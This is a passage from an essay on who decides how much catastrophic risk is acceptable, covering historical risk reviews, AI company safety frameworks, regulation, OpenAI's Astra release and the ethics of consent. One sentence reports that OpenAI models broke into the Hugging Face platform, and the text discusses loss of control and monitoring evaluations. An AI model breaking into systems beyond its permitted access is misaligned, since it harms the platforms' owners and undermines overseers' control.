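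A committee of the US National Research Council had already proposed involving affected people much earlier in the process. Its 1996 report, *Understanding Risk*, recommends alternating between *analysis*, in which experts use systematic methods to answer factual questions, and *deliberation*, in which officials, scientists and affected people discuss what to ask and what the answers mean. The group first decides what to study. Experts then bring back their results, and the group may find that it needs to know something else.

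The reason for starting so early is that whoever frames the problem can rule out some answers before the research begins. *Judgment in the Risk Decision Process*, a chapter of the National Academies report, gives several examples. In the 1970s, analysts compared the risks of coal and nuclear power without considering whether the country could slow its growing demand for electricity. In California, officials studied the health risks of spraying malathion against the Mediterranean fruit fly. They assumed that the flies had recently arrived on imported fruit and that spraying would eradicate them. Some critics believed the flies were already breeding in the state. If so, spraying would fail, even a perfect estimate of malathion's dangers would be of little use, and biological pest control would be worth considering.

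Residents can also know that an estimate leaves out what they care about most. Chester, Pennsylvania, was a city of about 40,000 people, many of them poor and Black, with two oil refineries, a waste incinerator and other hazardous sites. When a company wanted to add a plant for cleaning contaminated soil, the state proposed to estimate the extra risk from the plant alone. Residents objected that they already had more than their share of pollution. The US Environmental Protection Agency then agreed to study all the city's pollution together, including how a new hazard might affect people whose health was already poor. The residents had got the toxicologists to study the city's combined risks without disputing any toxicology.

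Counting only deaths can be just as misleading. In Brazil in 1987, two men looking for scrap metal broke open a capsule of radioactive caesium. Four people died and about 50 others needed treatment. The clean-up cost $20 million, and the wholesale value of the surrounding state's farm produce fell by half.

Alternating between analysis and deliberation takes time and money, and the 1996 committee did not want it used for every routine decision. This process also leaves the final say with the agency. The residents of Chester changed what the government measured, but they had no right to refuse the plant.

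### When physicists judged a risk to everyone

On the two best-known occasions when scientists considered whether their own work might destroy the world, nobody applied any arrangement of this kind.

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked whether an atomic bomb could get hot enough to start nuclear fusion in the air's nitrogen, which might then spread through the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer took the problem to Arthur Compton, a leader of the American bomb project. Hans Bethe and others calculated that the fireball would lose energy faster than fusion could supply it, so the reaction would die out. Physicists tested the first bomb at the Trinity site in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. In a report dated 1946, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller found that a chain reaction in the air was unlikely, but recommended further work because the argument was complicated and had little experimental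 support.

There are good reasons to doubt the story that Compton set a numerical limit on the risk of destroying the Earth. In a 1959 magazine article based on an interview with him, the novelist Pearl Buck wrote that he would have stopped the project if the chance was more than about three in a million, and that the calculations came out slightly lower. But Compton gave no number in his memoir, published three years earlier. He recalled deciding with Oppenheimer that nobody should make the bombs without a "firm and reliable conclusion" that they could not ignite the air or the sea. Bethe later rejected the story too, insisting that ignition was impossible and had never been a matter of odds.

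If Compton did set such a limit, he accepted a risk equivalent to about 7,000 expected deaths, since the world then had some 2.3 billion people. If he didn't, the physicists still had to decide when their calculations were reliable enough to risk everyone's lives on, which is an extreme case of Rudner's problem. They worked in wartime secrecy, and no legislature had told them how sure to be. Compton also wrote that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. That was a value judgment about the alternative, and Germany had already surrendered by the time of the test.

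The second case began publicly in 1999, when newspapers reported fears that a new particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory, in New York State, might destroy the planet. The laboratory's director asked four physicists, including Wit Busza and Robert Jaffe, to review the possibilities. One was the creation of a "strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter that might convert everything it touched into more of itself. The physicists argued from theory that dangerous strangelets were extremely unlikely. They also argued that cosmic rays have been hitting the Moon for billions of years, in collisions similar to those in the collider, without destroying it. Another group, at the European laboratory CERN, used similar astronomical evidence to put the chance of catastrophe below 1 in 50 million.

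In *A Critical Look at Risk Assessments for Global Catastrophes* (2004), the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent accepted that the danger was probably very small, but objected to how the physicists had decided that their bounds were small enough. With 6 billion people on Earth, a 1 in 50 million chance of killing everyone means 120 expected deaths. Nobody would approve a physics experiment expected to kill 120 people, yet a chance of 1 in 50 million had sounded reassuring. The most cautious of the Brookhaven reviewers' bounds allowed up to 60,000 expected deaths. Kent compared the bounds with the rules for protecting the public from radiation, and concluded that a consistent limit on the chance of killing everyone would be about one in a million billion per year, even without counting future generations.

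The astronomical evidence gave only an upper limit on the risk rather than an estimate of it, and the reviewers' theoretical arguments suggested that the risk was far lower. The reviewers had at first presented the astronomical evidence as sufficient by itself but later dropped that claim. The collider started up in 2000, and no disaster followed, as almost everyone had expected.

Kent wanted people to agree on an acceptable level of risk before anybody calculated whether an experiment met it, and he wanted experts with no stake in the experiment to take part. Busza, one of the reviewers, led an experiment at the collider. This doesn't make his physics wrong, and few people without a stake in the subject would have known enough to do the review. But the physicists who wanted the collider were in effect also judging what chance of ending the world was acceptable. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts,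 had set a precedent for a different approach in the 1970s, when it asked a panel of residents to review local DNA research.

### What carries over to AI?

The published limits transfer poorly to AI catastrophes, which have no record of past accidents. The HSE could judge that workers tolerated a risk of up to about 1 in 1,000 because it had decades of accident records, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could compare reactors with car crashes and cancer. These figures describe harms that happen often enough to count, or accidents that would leave most of the country unharmed.

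The British limits also lead to very different limits on the risk of human extinction, depending on which one is used. If a regulator applied the limit for members of the public, 1 in 10,000 a year, to everyone on Earth, it would permit a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of extinction, or 800,000 expected deaths a year. The HSE's limit for an accident that kills 50 people is 1 in 5,000 a year. If the permitted probability shrank in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit for killing 8 billion would be about 1 in 800 billion a year. The HSE proposed neither calculation. The second limit is 80 million times as strict as the first because it treats extinction as a single accident rather than as a separate small risk to each person. Jones and Bostrom left this choice out of their models, but a regulator would have to make it.

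Even the looser limit would be demanding. Spread over a century, the AI researchers' median answer of 10 per cent comes to about 1 in 1,000 a year, which is ten times the HSE's limit for the public. The comparison is rough because their answer includes permanent loss of human control as well as extinction. A regulator who took the survey at face value would have to call the risk intolerable. A judge following the Benzene decision would first ask whether the survey was substantial evidence, and Narayanan and Kapoor would say it was not. Under the rule in *Pfizer*, a government could act on much less than proof, but it would need more than conjecture and would have to explain its reasoning. The choice between these rules may well affect AI policy more than any particular percentage does.

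The rules about procedure are more useful. A government could fix its risk threshold for AI before it saw the estimates, as Kent suggested, so that nobody could adjust the threshold to fit them. AI companies already publish their own limits, but they also build the systems, so a government could require assessors with no stake in the answer. It could put the burden of proof on the developer. The European Commission points out that drug and pesticide laws already do this by treating a product as dangerous until its maker has done the scientific work to show otherwise. A government could also require published reasons, which let outsiders notice when the facts have changed, as the story of the potato shows.

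Some of the usual safeguards work only if officials can correct their mistakes. EU precautionary measures are provisional, so officials can lift a ban when better evidence arrives. American regulators learned a great deal from the accident at Three Mile Island. But if regulators permit an AI system that causes human extinction, nobody will be left to review the decision or learn from it. They could still review a wrongful ban on a beneficial system, although, as Bostrom would point out, people whom the system would have saved may die in the meantime.

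A government's political mandate also ends at its borders. The American safety goals protect people who live within a few miles of a reactor, and those people can vote for the president who appoints the commissioners. The SPS Agreement lets a country keep out beef that it considers dangerous, but no country can keep out an AI catastrophe. If the United States or China decides how much risk from superintelligence is acceptable, it also decides for people in Brazil and Nigeria, who elected neither government and have no agency to appeal to.

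## Who decides today how much catastrophic risk from AI is acceptable?

As of October 2026, no government seems to have told AI developers what probability of catastrophe is too high. The companies that build the most advanced systems therefore decide for themselves, under rules they wrote and can change. Governments increasingly make them publish those rules, and outsiders sometimes test the systems, but the companies still decide whether to accept the risk.

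### How company safety frameworks work

Most of the leading developers have a *safety framework*, a published policy for preventing the worst harms their systems might cause. OpenAI calls its policy the Preparedness Framework, and its rival Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy. The details differ, but the procedure usually goes something like this:

1. The company picks a few dangers to watch for, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control.
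2. For each danger it sets one or more *capability thresholds*. These are levels of AI ability that trigger safeguards or a halt, and they take the place of a direct limit on risk.
3. Its staff test each new model to see whether it has reached a threshold.
4. If it has, the company adds safeguards. It might protect the model better against theft, block harmful requests or restrict who can use it.
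5. Somebody at the company decides whether the safeguards are good enough and whether to release the model.

Companies test what AI models can do because abilities are much easier to measure than risks. A tester can give a model a hundred hacking problems and count how many it solves. To estimate the risk, she would also need to know how many criminals want to use the model, how skilled they are and how well their targets can defend themselves.

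### The risk tolerance inside a capability threshold

A company that sets a capability threshold has also decided how much risk to accept, whether or not it has worked out the figure. Suppose a developer adds safeguards only once a model can reliably help a novice to make a biological weapon. It releases a model just below that level without them. Imagine that ten groups a year try to make such a weapon, and that this model raises each group's chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2,000. The extra chance of an attack is about

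10 × (1/2,000 − 1/10,000) = 0.4 per cent a year

If an attack would kill 100,000 people, the company has accepted about 400 expected deaths a year. If a hundred groups were trying, the same threshold would permit an extra risk of nearly 4 per cent a year, even though the model would be no more capable. These numbers are invented, but any capability threshold permits some risk. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) similarly observes that capability thresholds can contain an implicit risk tolerance.

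Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, wanted companies to state that tolerance openly. When they wrote, only three companies had published frameworks, and none appeared to have a clear limit on the likelihood and severity of the harm it would accept. They proposed that companies work in this order:

1. Set a risk threshold. For example, a system must not raise the chance of a certain amount of damage from cybercrime by more than a certain number of percentage points.
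2. Map the ways in which a model's abilities could lead to that harm.
3. Find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the threshold, and require safeguards from there on.

In the example with ten groups, a company that accepted an extra risk of only 0.1 per cent a year would need safeguards for any model that raised a group's chance of success above 1 in 5,000. It would therefore have to act on weaker models than a company that accepted more risk.

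Setting the limit before estimating the risk, as Kent proposed for physics experiments, makes it harder to adjust the limit to fit the estimate. It also lets a company hold different dangers to the same standard. Without a common measure, the company might accept ten times as much risk from cyberattacks as from biological weapons and not notice.

However, Koessler and colleagues thought that estimates of AI risk were too unreliable to support a strict rule, and that such a rule would give companies a reason to produce low estimates. They recommended that companies continue to rely mainly on capability thresholds and use risk thresholds to help set them. There was also no obvious number to copy from other industries. In a survey they cited, regulators' limits on accidents that kill 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year. They concluded that regulators were ultimately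 "the most legitimate actors" to define risk thresholds for AI, and that companies should experiment with their own in the meantime.

### Do any companies state a limit?

By late 2025 twelve companies had published frontier safety frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues assessed all twelve for the non-profit SaferAI in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). They took 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each framework on each criterion from 0 per cent, if the company did not mention it, to 100 per cent. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 33. The median was 18. A company that matched the highest score on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so most companies could have scored much higher by adopting measures already in other companies' frameworks.

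The companies did especially badly on setting a risk tolerance, meaning the most risk they are willing to accept. Meta scored 22 per cent, OpenAI 16 and xAI 13, and almost all the others scored below 10. Some companies state how severe a harm they have in mind, but none states how likely a harm it would accept.

| Company | Harm described in its framework | Highest probability allowed |
|---|---|---|
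| OpenAI | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | None stated |
| xAI | More than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism | None stated |
| Meta | A list of catastrophic outcomes, such as widespread economic damage from fraud | None stated |
| Google DeepMind | "Severe harm", which it does not define | None stated |

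OpenAI's figure therefore doesn't show whether the company would accept a 1 in 100 chance of thousands of deaths or only a 1 in a million chance. The frameworks are even vaguer about loss of control. xAI sets no tolerance for it. Google DeepMind declined to set acceptance criteria for *misalignment*, where an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend, because it considered its thresholds for this danger exploratory. Nobody understands this danger well, so being tentative is reasonable, but most of the argument about human extinction concerns it.

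Almost all the companies scored zero for seeking outside guidance or public input on their risk tolerance. Only four scored as high as 50 per cent for a clear policy of halting development if their safeguards fell short, and one of those, xAI, wrote only that it "may" temporarily shut a system down.

These scores involve a good deal of judgment. SaferAI chose and weighted the criteria, and it had helped G42, the company in third place, write its framework. The researchers read only the published frameworks, so they would have missed any stricter limit that a company keeps private. But outsiders can't object to a private limit or notice when the company relaxes it.

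### Measuring risk against what rivals have done

Some companies judge a new model by its *marginal risk*, the amount it adds to the risk that already exists. This can be sensible, since a chatbot that only repeats what a criminal could find in any library book adds very little danger. Koessler and colleagues think marginal risk is usually the better measure when AI worsens an existing problem such as cybercrime, as long as companies state the increase in absolute terms. Percentages alone can mislead, because a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than the same percentage rise in deaths from shark attacks.

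The baseline is hard to choose. A company might compare its model with a world without AI, with the models already on the market, or with those it expects its rivals to release soon. Suppose that without AI there would be a 1 per cent chance each year of a cyberattack that kills thousands of people, and that every developer's rule allows a new model to add up to half a percentage point to the risk with the models already available. After ten releases, the chance could be 6 per cent a year, even though every developer followed its rule and nobody decided that 6 per cent was acceptable.

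Stelling and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic allowed themselves to consider competitors' practices when deciding whether their safeguards were adequate. In the May 2025 version of its policy, Anthropic explained that it might lower its requirements if another developer had a dangerous model without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic's own addition to the risk would be small. Meta promised to stop only if its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. Koessler and colleagues had warned that if companies took their rivals' expected models into account, each might behave recklessly partly because it expected the others to.

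Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that, in established risk management, an organisation should set its criteria for acceptable risk at the planning stage, before it identifies particular dangers. It then compares its risk estimates with those criteria and reduces the risk until it meets them. A company can hardly do this if it loosens its criteria whenever a rival releases something dangerous.

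Ziosi and colleagues warn that some emerging AI safety practices may undermine established risk management. They look for unsolved problems at every stage of the process, deliberately without proposing solutions, and sort them into those where scientists disagree, those where AI fits badly with existing methods, and those where organisations have failed to apply agreed methods.

Standards define risk differently. The general standard ISO 31000 defines it as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, while ISO/IEC Guide 51, a safety standard, is about harm to people. Under the first definition, a company could count falling behind a competitor as a risk and weigh it against the chance of killing people who have nothing to do with the company.

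### What governments require

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to define thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless adequately reduced. According to Raman and colleagues, 27 countries and the EU also announced that they intended to define such thresholds before the next summit, in Paris. The companies' promise led to the twelve frameworks, but the governments' announcement has had less effect. In August 2025, six months after the Paris summit, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) found that it was still unclear which thresholds would be appropriate or how to set them. The companies' promise also doesn't specify who decides which risks are intolerable, and in practice each company has decided for itself.

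The EU has done more to hold companies accountable for their risk thresholds. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. They can show that they comply by signing a code of practice. Stelling and colleagues explain that signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets certain requirements. Each company must define and justify its own criteria for accepting a risk, based mainly on what its models can do, and officials review those criteria.

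Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information, evaluate a model, order a company to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines. If officials rejected a company's criteria as too lax, they would in effect be setting a limit themselves. But neither the Act nor the code sets a maximum probability for them to apply, so they would have to justify each decision separately.

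California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a framework that also covers models they use only internally. A company that breaks its own framework can be liable for up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is still unclear. This gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks, which are harder to break. The law defines a catastrophic risk partly as one that could involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Like OpenAI and xAI, California's legislators specified a severity but no maximum acceptable probability. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also relies on developers to write and publish their own safety policies and sets no maximum probability.

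The White House has turned to voluntary promises. The Associated Press reported that on 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board committees. Nobody can enforce it in court. An auditor could tell the public whether a company had followed its own procedures, but someone else would still have to decide how much risk those procedures should allow.

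### OpenAI's decision to release Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach Critical, the highest level in its framework. The rating was for cybersecurity. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model is Critical in this area if it can find unknown flaws in secure systems by itself, or plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets with little or no human guidance. A Critical rating describes what a model can do, not how likely it is to cause a catastrophe.

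The decision took about four weeks:

- On 7 August, OpenAI, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), announced that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. Its evidence came from its own tests and from expert assessments. It paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and planned to ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to test the model before release.
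- On 18 August, OpenAI, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), explained why it had slowed down development. Besides the early results on Astra, it cited an incident in which other OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.
- On 1 September, OpenAI, in *Path to Astra* (2026), announced that further tests had led it to classify Astra as Critical, and that the model needed stronger safeguards during development and before release.
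- On 3 September it released Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it the most capable model that the company has ever broadly deployed.

OpenAI restricted access to some of Astra's abilities. The Japanese news site ITmedia NEWS, in *OpenAI、「GPT-6 Astra」を一部組織向けに公開 サイバー能力が初の「Critical」に* (2026), reports that the released version was for defensive use only, and that OpenAI would open the advanced functions in stages through Daybreak, its programme for people who defend computer systems. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI also warned that the safeguards might wrongly flag ordinary customers' legitimate work as misuse and interrupt it, even when it had nothing to do with cybersecurity.

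OpenAI did most of the testing of GPT-6 Astra itself, but its technical report on the model, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), also lists tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute and by Apollo Research, a private organisation that evaluates AI systems. Both organisations examined whether the model behaved as its developers intended, and the institute also examined how well people could monitor it.

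OpenAI alone accepted the risk. The outside testers could influence its decision, but Stelling and colleagues had found that the company's framework let it decide whether anyone outside should verify its safeguards against misuse. The framework therefore gave no veto to the testers, and no formal role to the hospitals, banks and power companies that criminals might attack with Astra's help.

OpenAI's handling of this has a lot in its favor. It disclosed the danger before it was certain, paused some of its work and kept the most dangerous functions from most users. Withholding a model like Astra would also have been risky, because defenders can use it to find flaws and fix them before criminals find them. A careful regulator might well have made the same decision.

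But outsiders can't easily tell whether the safeguards were enough. In the version of the framework that Stelling and colleagues assessed, OpenAI promised to "halt further development" at Critical thresholds. It described security measures in detail for models at the next level down, High, but not for Critical ones. OpenAI therefore still had to decide which measures would be adequate for a Critical model, and companies find it hardest to be strict about that when a valuable product is nearly ready to sell. The framework also set no maximum probability of severe harm, so readers can check that Astra crossed the threshold and that OpenAI added safeguards, but they have no limit to compare the remaining risk against.

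### Who do specialists think should set the thresholds?

In September and October 2024, before most of these frameworks existed, Schuett and colleagues surveyed specialists in AI and AI policy on this question. The specialists worked in government, business, universities and civil society, and many came from a network run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Of the 379 people they invited, 166 took part. Respondents rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

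| Who should set thresholds? | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Panels including governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |
| Governments and AI companies | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| AI companies alone for now, but eventually governments | −1.03 |
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |

Of all 98 statements, the least popular was that companies alone should set thresholds, which is roughly the arrangement in most of the world today. Respondents strongly agreed that conflicts of interest could affect how thresholds are set (1.54) and that companies might play down risks to stay below them (1.44). The most popular statement was that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56).

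A panel is an appealing answer partly because it leaves open the hardest part of the question, which is who should prevail if the company on the panel wants to accept a risk and the affected people do not. The survey didn't establish this.

Respondents also rated who should give input. Academic and research institutions came first (1.43), followed by civil society, intergovernmental organisations, AI companies and the people most affected (1.04). The general public came last (0.66), and some respondents doubted that people without technical knowledge could contribute much. Respondents gave almost equal support to basing risk thresholds on expert opinion, limits from other industries and cost-benefit analysis (all about 0.6). On average, they were neutral (−0.02) about basing thresholds on the risks people accept in everyday life, as Starr did.

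Respondents agreed less about what a threshold should do. They wanted authorities to be able to enforce thresholds (1.46), but their average rating was zero on whether a company should be strictly forbidden to release a system that exceeds a risk threshold. Many thought risk estimates were too unreliable to justify such a ban. Respondents disagreed most about whether any thresholds should depend on the computing power used to train a model, which is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger.

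Opinions also differed by employer, as they did among Lynn's scientists. People outside the private sector clearly favoured requiring companies to notify an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold (1.33), while people in the private sector were much less enthusiastic (0.50). When asked whether capability thresholds should be based on risk thresholds, as Koessler and colleagues had proposed, people outside the private sector averaged 0.70 and those in it averaged −0.08. The private-sector respondents might have known more about how hard it is to estimate risk, but a stated limit on risk would also constrain their employers more.

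The OECD also invited the general public to answer six open questions on its website, and 45 people did. Twelve emphasised expert assessment as a way to set thresholds, and eight emphasised public consultation. The responses are weak evidence of what the public thinks, because the organisers advertised the consultation by email and on LinkedIn, and at least three participants had also taken part in the expert survey. The expert survey has a different limit, since who should decide is not a technical question.

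### The developers' case for deciding themselves

Developers can reasonably reply that they know their models best. They run the tests, see how customers use the models and employ many of the people who understand them. An agency might take months to learn what a company's engineers already know, and by then there may be a newer model. The benzene limit that OSHA issued in 1978 did not come back into force until 1987, and modern chatbots have existed for less than those nine years.

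This is a strong argument for letting companies make many of the technical decisions, but a much weaker one for letting them choose how much risk other people should bear. Aircraft manufacturers know more about their planes than regulators do, but American aviation guidance, which Koessler and colleagues cite, still limits the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight to one in a billion per hour of flying. The engineers then work out how to meet that limit. AI companies also lack some relevant information that governments have, such as intelligence about which terrorists or criminals might misuse a model and where a country is most vulnerable.

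Developers can also point out that somebody has to decide, and that no regulator has given them a limit. This explains why companies decide now, but it doesn't entitle them to keep deciding once a legislature or an agency is willing to take over. It also doesn't excuse them from publishing the probability of severe harm they would accept. If they have no number, they could at least explain what evidence would persuade them to stop.

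The argument that a rival may go ahead anyway has had the most visible effect on company policy. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy. Semafor reported that the company had dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. If a careful developer stops and a careless one takes its place, the world could end up in more danger. Fischhoff's point that people accept options rather than risks applies here, because a company that can't stop its rivals can't choose a world without dangerous AI.

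The argument depends on some facts that a company is badly placed to judge, such as whether it is more careful than its rivals and whether its own progress makes them hurry. Even if a company judges both correctly, the companies together may accept a risk that none of them would choose. Suppose two developers create a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe if both go ahead, 8 per cent if only one does, and 1 per cent if neither does. A developer that stops alone reduces the risk by only two percentage points, which may not seem enough to justify giving up its business. If both stopped, the risk would fall by nine points.

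Neither company can choose the 1 per cent option by itself, but a government with authority over both could choose it for them. If one company is in California and the other is in China, no government has authority over both, and each government can make the same excuse as the companies.

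## Does exposing everyone to a risk require their agreement?

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after three years of research there and at OpenAI. According to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*, he wrote that both companies were racing to build superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who puts the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent, reassured the public that the company was "trying its best". Even if it is, that answers only part of the complaint, because being careful, even with good odds, doesn't entitle a company to risk people's lives without their agreement.

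### The patient's right to refuse

Medicine has the best-known rules about agreeing to a risk. Doctors once relied on patients to trust their decisions, often on the assumption that "doctor knows best", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*. During the twentieth century, informed consent replaced this approach and put patients in charge of their own care. The Nuremberg Code, a response to Nazi experiments on prisoners, made voluntary consent "absolutely essential" in research on human beings. MacLean, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2012), in *Informed Consent and the Construction of Values*, say that consent distinguishes life-saving surgery from assault with a deadly weapon.

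The surgeon in the first section was permitted to perform an operation with a 2 per cent chance of death because the woman had agreed to it, not just because the odds were good. Operating on the man who declined would have wronged him even if it had cured him.

People can't individually accept or refuse the risks of AI, because decisions about developing it affect everyone. A surgeon would face a similar problem if she had to operate on two patients or on neither, and a woman in pain consented while a man refused. Respecting the man's refusal would leave the woman in pain because of a choice she didn't make, but operating would expose the man to a risk he had turned down. Informed consent doesn't settle what to do when people who want different things must share an outcome, and AI developers face this problem with about 8 billion people.

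Medical research that endangers bystanders is a closer parallel. An independent panel of experts considered whether researchers could ethically infect healthy volunteers with Zika, a virus that can cause severe birth defects. The volunteers could agree to the risk, but a partner who caught the virus from one of them would not have. *Bystander risk, social value, and ethics of human research*, written by members of the panel, reports that they did not find enough value in such a trial to justify it at the time. The paper proposes a new procedure for reviewing risks to bystanders in advance, which is not the same as asking every possible bystander for consent. Most people are in roughly the same position as these bystanders when AI companies expose them to risk, but no panel has to approve what the companies do.

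### Actual, implied and hypothetical consent

In *Risk and Consent* (1982), the philosopher Douglas MacLean says he thinks consent is the most promising way to justify risks that a central authority imposes on a whole society. He doubts that appeals to justice, rights or efficiency will do much to justify them. He concedes that nobody can obtain actual consent from a large population, so he considers what a reasonable person would agree to and describes three models of indirect consent. Each model does more to justify such decisions than the one before it, but is also more controversial.

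*Actual* consent, such as a patient signing a form, is the least controversial kind, but requiring it from everyone would let any one person stop an AI project. No AI company has asked the world's population for such consent.

Observers infer *implied* consent from people's behaviour. A passenger who boards a plane, knowing that planes sometimes crash, has accepted that risk for the flight. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, but this is poor evidence that they accept the risks of AI, because their choice doesn't affect their exposure. A student who asks a chatbot for help with an essay hasn't agreed that anybody may build superintelligence, and she would be in just as much danger if she wrote the essay herself. Fischhoff gives the most weight to past decisions that were well informed, thoughtful and uncoerced.

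*Hypothetical* consent is what people would agree to if someone explained the choice and asked them. Doctors rely on it when they treat an unconscious patient. It can justify almost anything if whoever invokes it is free to assume that people would agree. Enoch, in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, finds it puzzling because it seems to matter in many cases, yet there are principled reasons to think it can't. To help explain this, he distinguishes two concerns about autonomy. *Sovereignty* is, roughly, having the last word on one's own affairs, while *nonalienation* is living in accordance with one's own deep commitments. A government that studied its citizens' values and followed them faithfully might spare them a future they would find alien, but it would still have given them no say. Unlike an unconscious patient, most of the people exposed to AI can be asked whether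 they agree.

Hansson also objects to hypothetical consent because reasonable people follow different rules when they face a risk. If a theorist assumes that they all follow the same rule, they will agree, but the rule already determines the answer and their agreement adds nothing. By Jones's figures, people given the same facts about growth and a 1 per cent annual risk would accept a total extinction risk of 33 per cent at one level of risk aversion and only 2 per cent at another. Hypothetical consent could rule out a risk of 60 per cent, since neither group would accept it, but we can't use it to choose between 2 and 33 per cent without first deciding who counts as reasonable.

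### Is it wrong to endanger people who come to no harm?

Suppose a company launches a dangerous AI system and nothing goes wrong. It might argue that nobody has a complaint, since nobody was hurt.

*The Realm of Rights* (Thomson, 1990) is the best-known attempt to find out whether such people have been wronged. Judith Jarvis Thomson, an American moral philosopher, begins with actual harm. She holds that each of us has a claim against other people that they not harm us, and that someone can infringe this claim without being at fault. In one of her examples, a man comes home and switches on his hall light, as he does every evening. Through a series of coincidences nobody could have predicted, this causes a small flash of lightning next door, which burns his neighbour badly. He isn't to blame, but he has infringed the neighbour's claim. On this view, a company that tested its system conscientiously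 and then killed everyone by bad luck would have infringed the claims of everyone on Earth, and nobody would be left to compensate.

Thomson's example of pure risk is a game of Russian roulette. She imagines holding a gun to a man called Smith and pulling the trigger, with no bullet under the firing pin. Smith never finds out. Thomson denies that he has been harmed. He might have preferred a bruise to a chance of death, but that doesn't make the chance of death a harm.

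Thomson also doubts that Smith has a claim against the mere risk. Suppose a landowner carelessly throws a log onto the public highway. If imposing any risk infringes a claim, he has infringed the claim of everyone who could conceivably have tripped over it, including a man in Hong Kong who might have changed his plans and flown home. She would rather avoid that conclusion. Limiting the claim to high risks raises the questions of how high the risk must be and of which harm, since a person who trips might bruise a knee or break his neck. *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition* discusses an even smaller risk. When one person makes toast, the chance that another dies in a resulting fire may be one in billions, and it would be odd if the second person had a right that the first go without toast.

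Thomson concludes that the game of roulette was wrong because it imposed a high risk of harm on Smith and nothing in the circumstances made that permissible. We don't need to suppose that Smith had a claim against it to explain why it was wrong.

Thomson's reasons for doubting that there is a claim against risk apply much less to AI catastrophe. A change of travel plans wouldn't save anyone, because extinction would reach Hong Kong too. The harm is also definite. If Hubinger is right, the industry is running at least a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone alive, which is far closer to her roulette example than to her toast example. But AI, unlike roulette, might benefit Smith by curing his diseases, and Thomson allows that there can be good reasons for imposing even a high risk on someone. On her account, it would therefore be wrong for a company to run a 10 per cent risk of extinction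 to sell better advertising. Her account leaves open whether a company could run the same risk to prevent most deaths from disease, and it doesn't make the answer depend on whether people agreed.

Part of her discussion of the log suggests a different kind of agreement. She thinks throwing it is wrong largely because it is illegal, since the danger to everyone would rise sharply if people were generally free to dump things in the road. If the town had set aside a stretch of highway for dumping, the landowner would have done nothing wrong by using it, even though a particular man walks there every day. A public rule can therefore permit a risk that some of those exposed never accepted. But the man can at least take another route and complain to the town council, while people exposed to an AI catastrophe can't avoid it and have no world council to complain to.

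### The veto problem

Hansson instead proposes that everyone has a moral right not to be exposed to risks by other people, and then asks when something else overrides it. If nothing could, each person could veto almost everything others do, and the result would be what Hansson calls a "society of stalemates". You could forbid me to drive in your town because I might run you over, and I could forbid you to heat your house with coal because I breathe the smoke. Anyone downwind of a power station could close it.

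Even if most people accepted an AI system, one refusal per million people would still mean 8,000 vetoes. Some of the refusals would also be insincere. Fischhoff points out that people who know a technology depends on their consent have good reason to hold out for more than the risk is worth to them, and that the best-informed people might make the most unreasonable demands.

Hansson therefore needs a rule that lets people drive without letting them sacrifice one another. He rejects the usual method of comparing total benefits with total risks, using the example of a gas leak in a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only repairman who knows how to fix it, with a 90 per cent chance that he dies, or release the gas, which gives each of 10,000 neighbours a 1 in 1,000 chance of death. The expected deaths are 0.9 if she sends him and 10 if she releases the gas, so the totals favour sending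 him. Hansson thinks a rational manager might still refuse, because it would be unfair to him.

Hansson tries out a series of rules, each meant to fix a fault in the previous one. The last column applies these rules to AI, which he does not discuss.

| You may expose a person to a risk if… | Ordinary risks | AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
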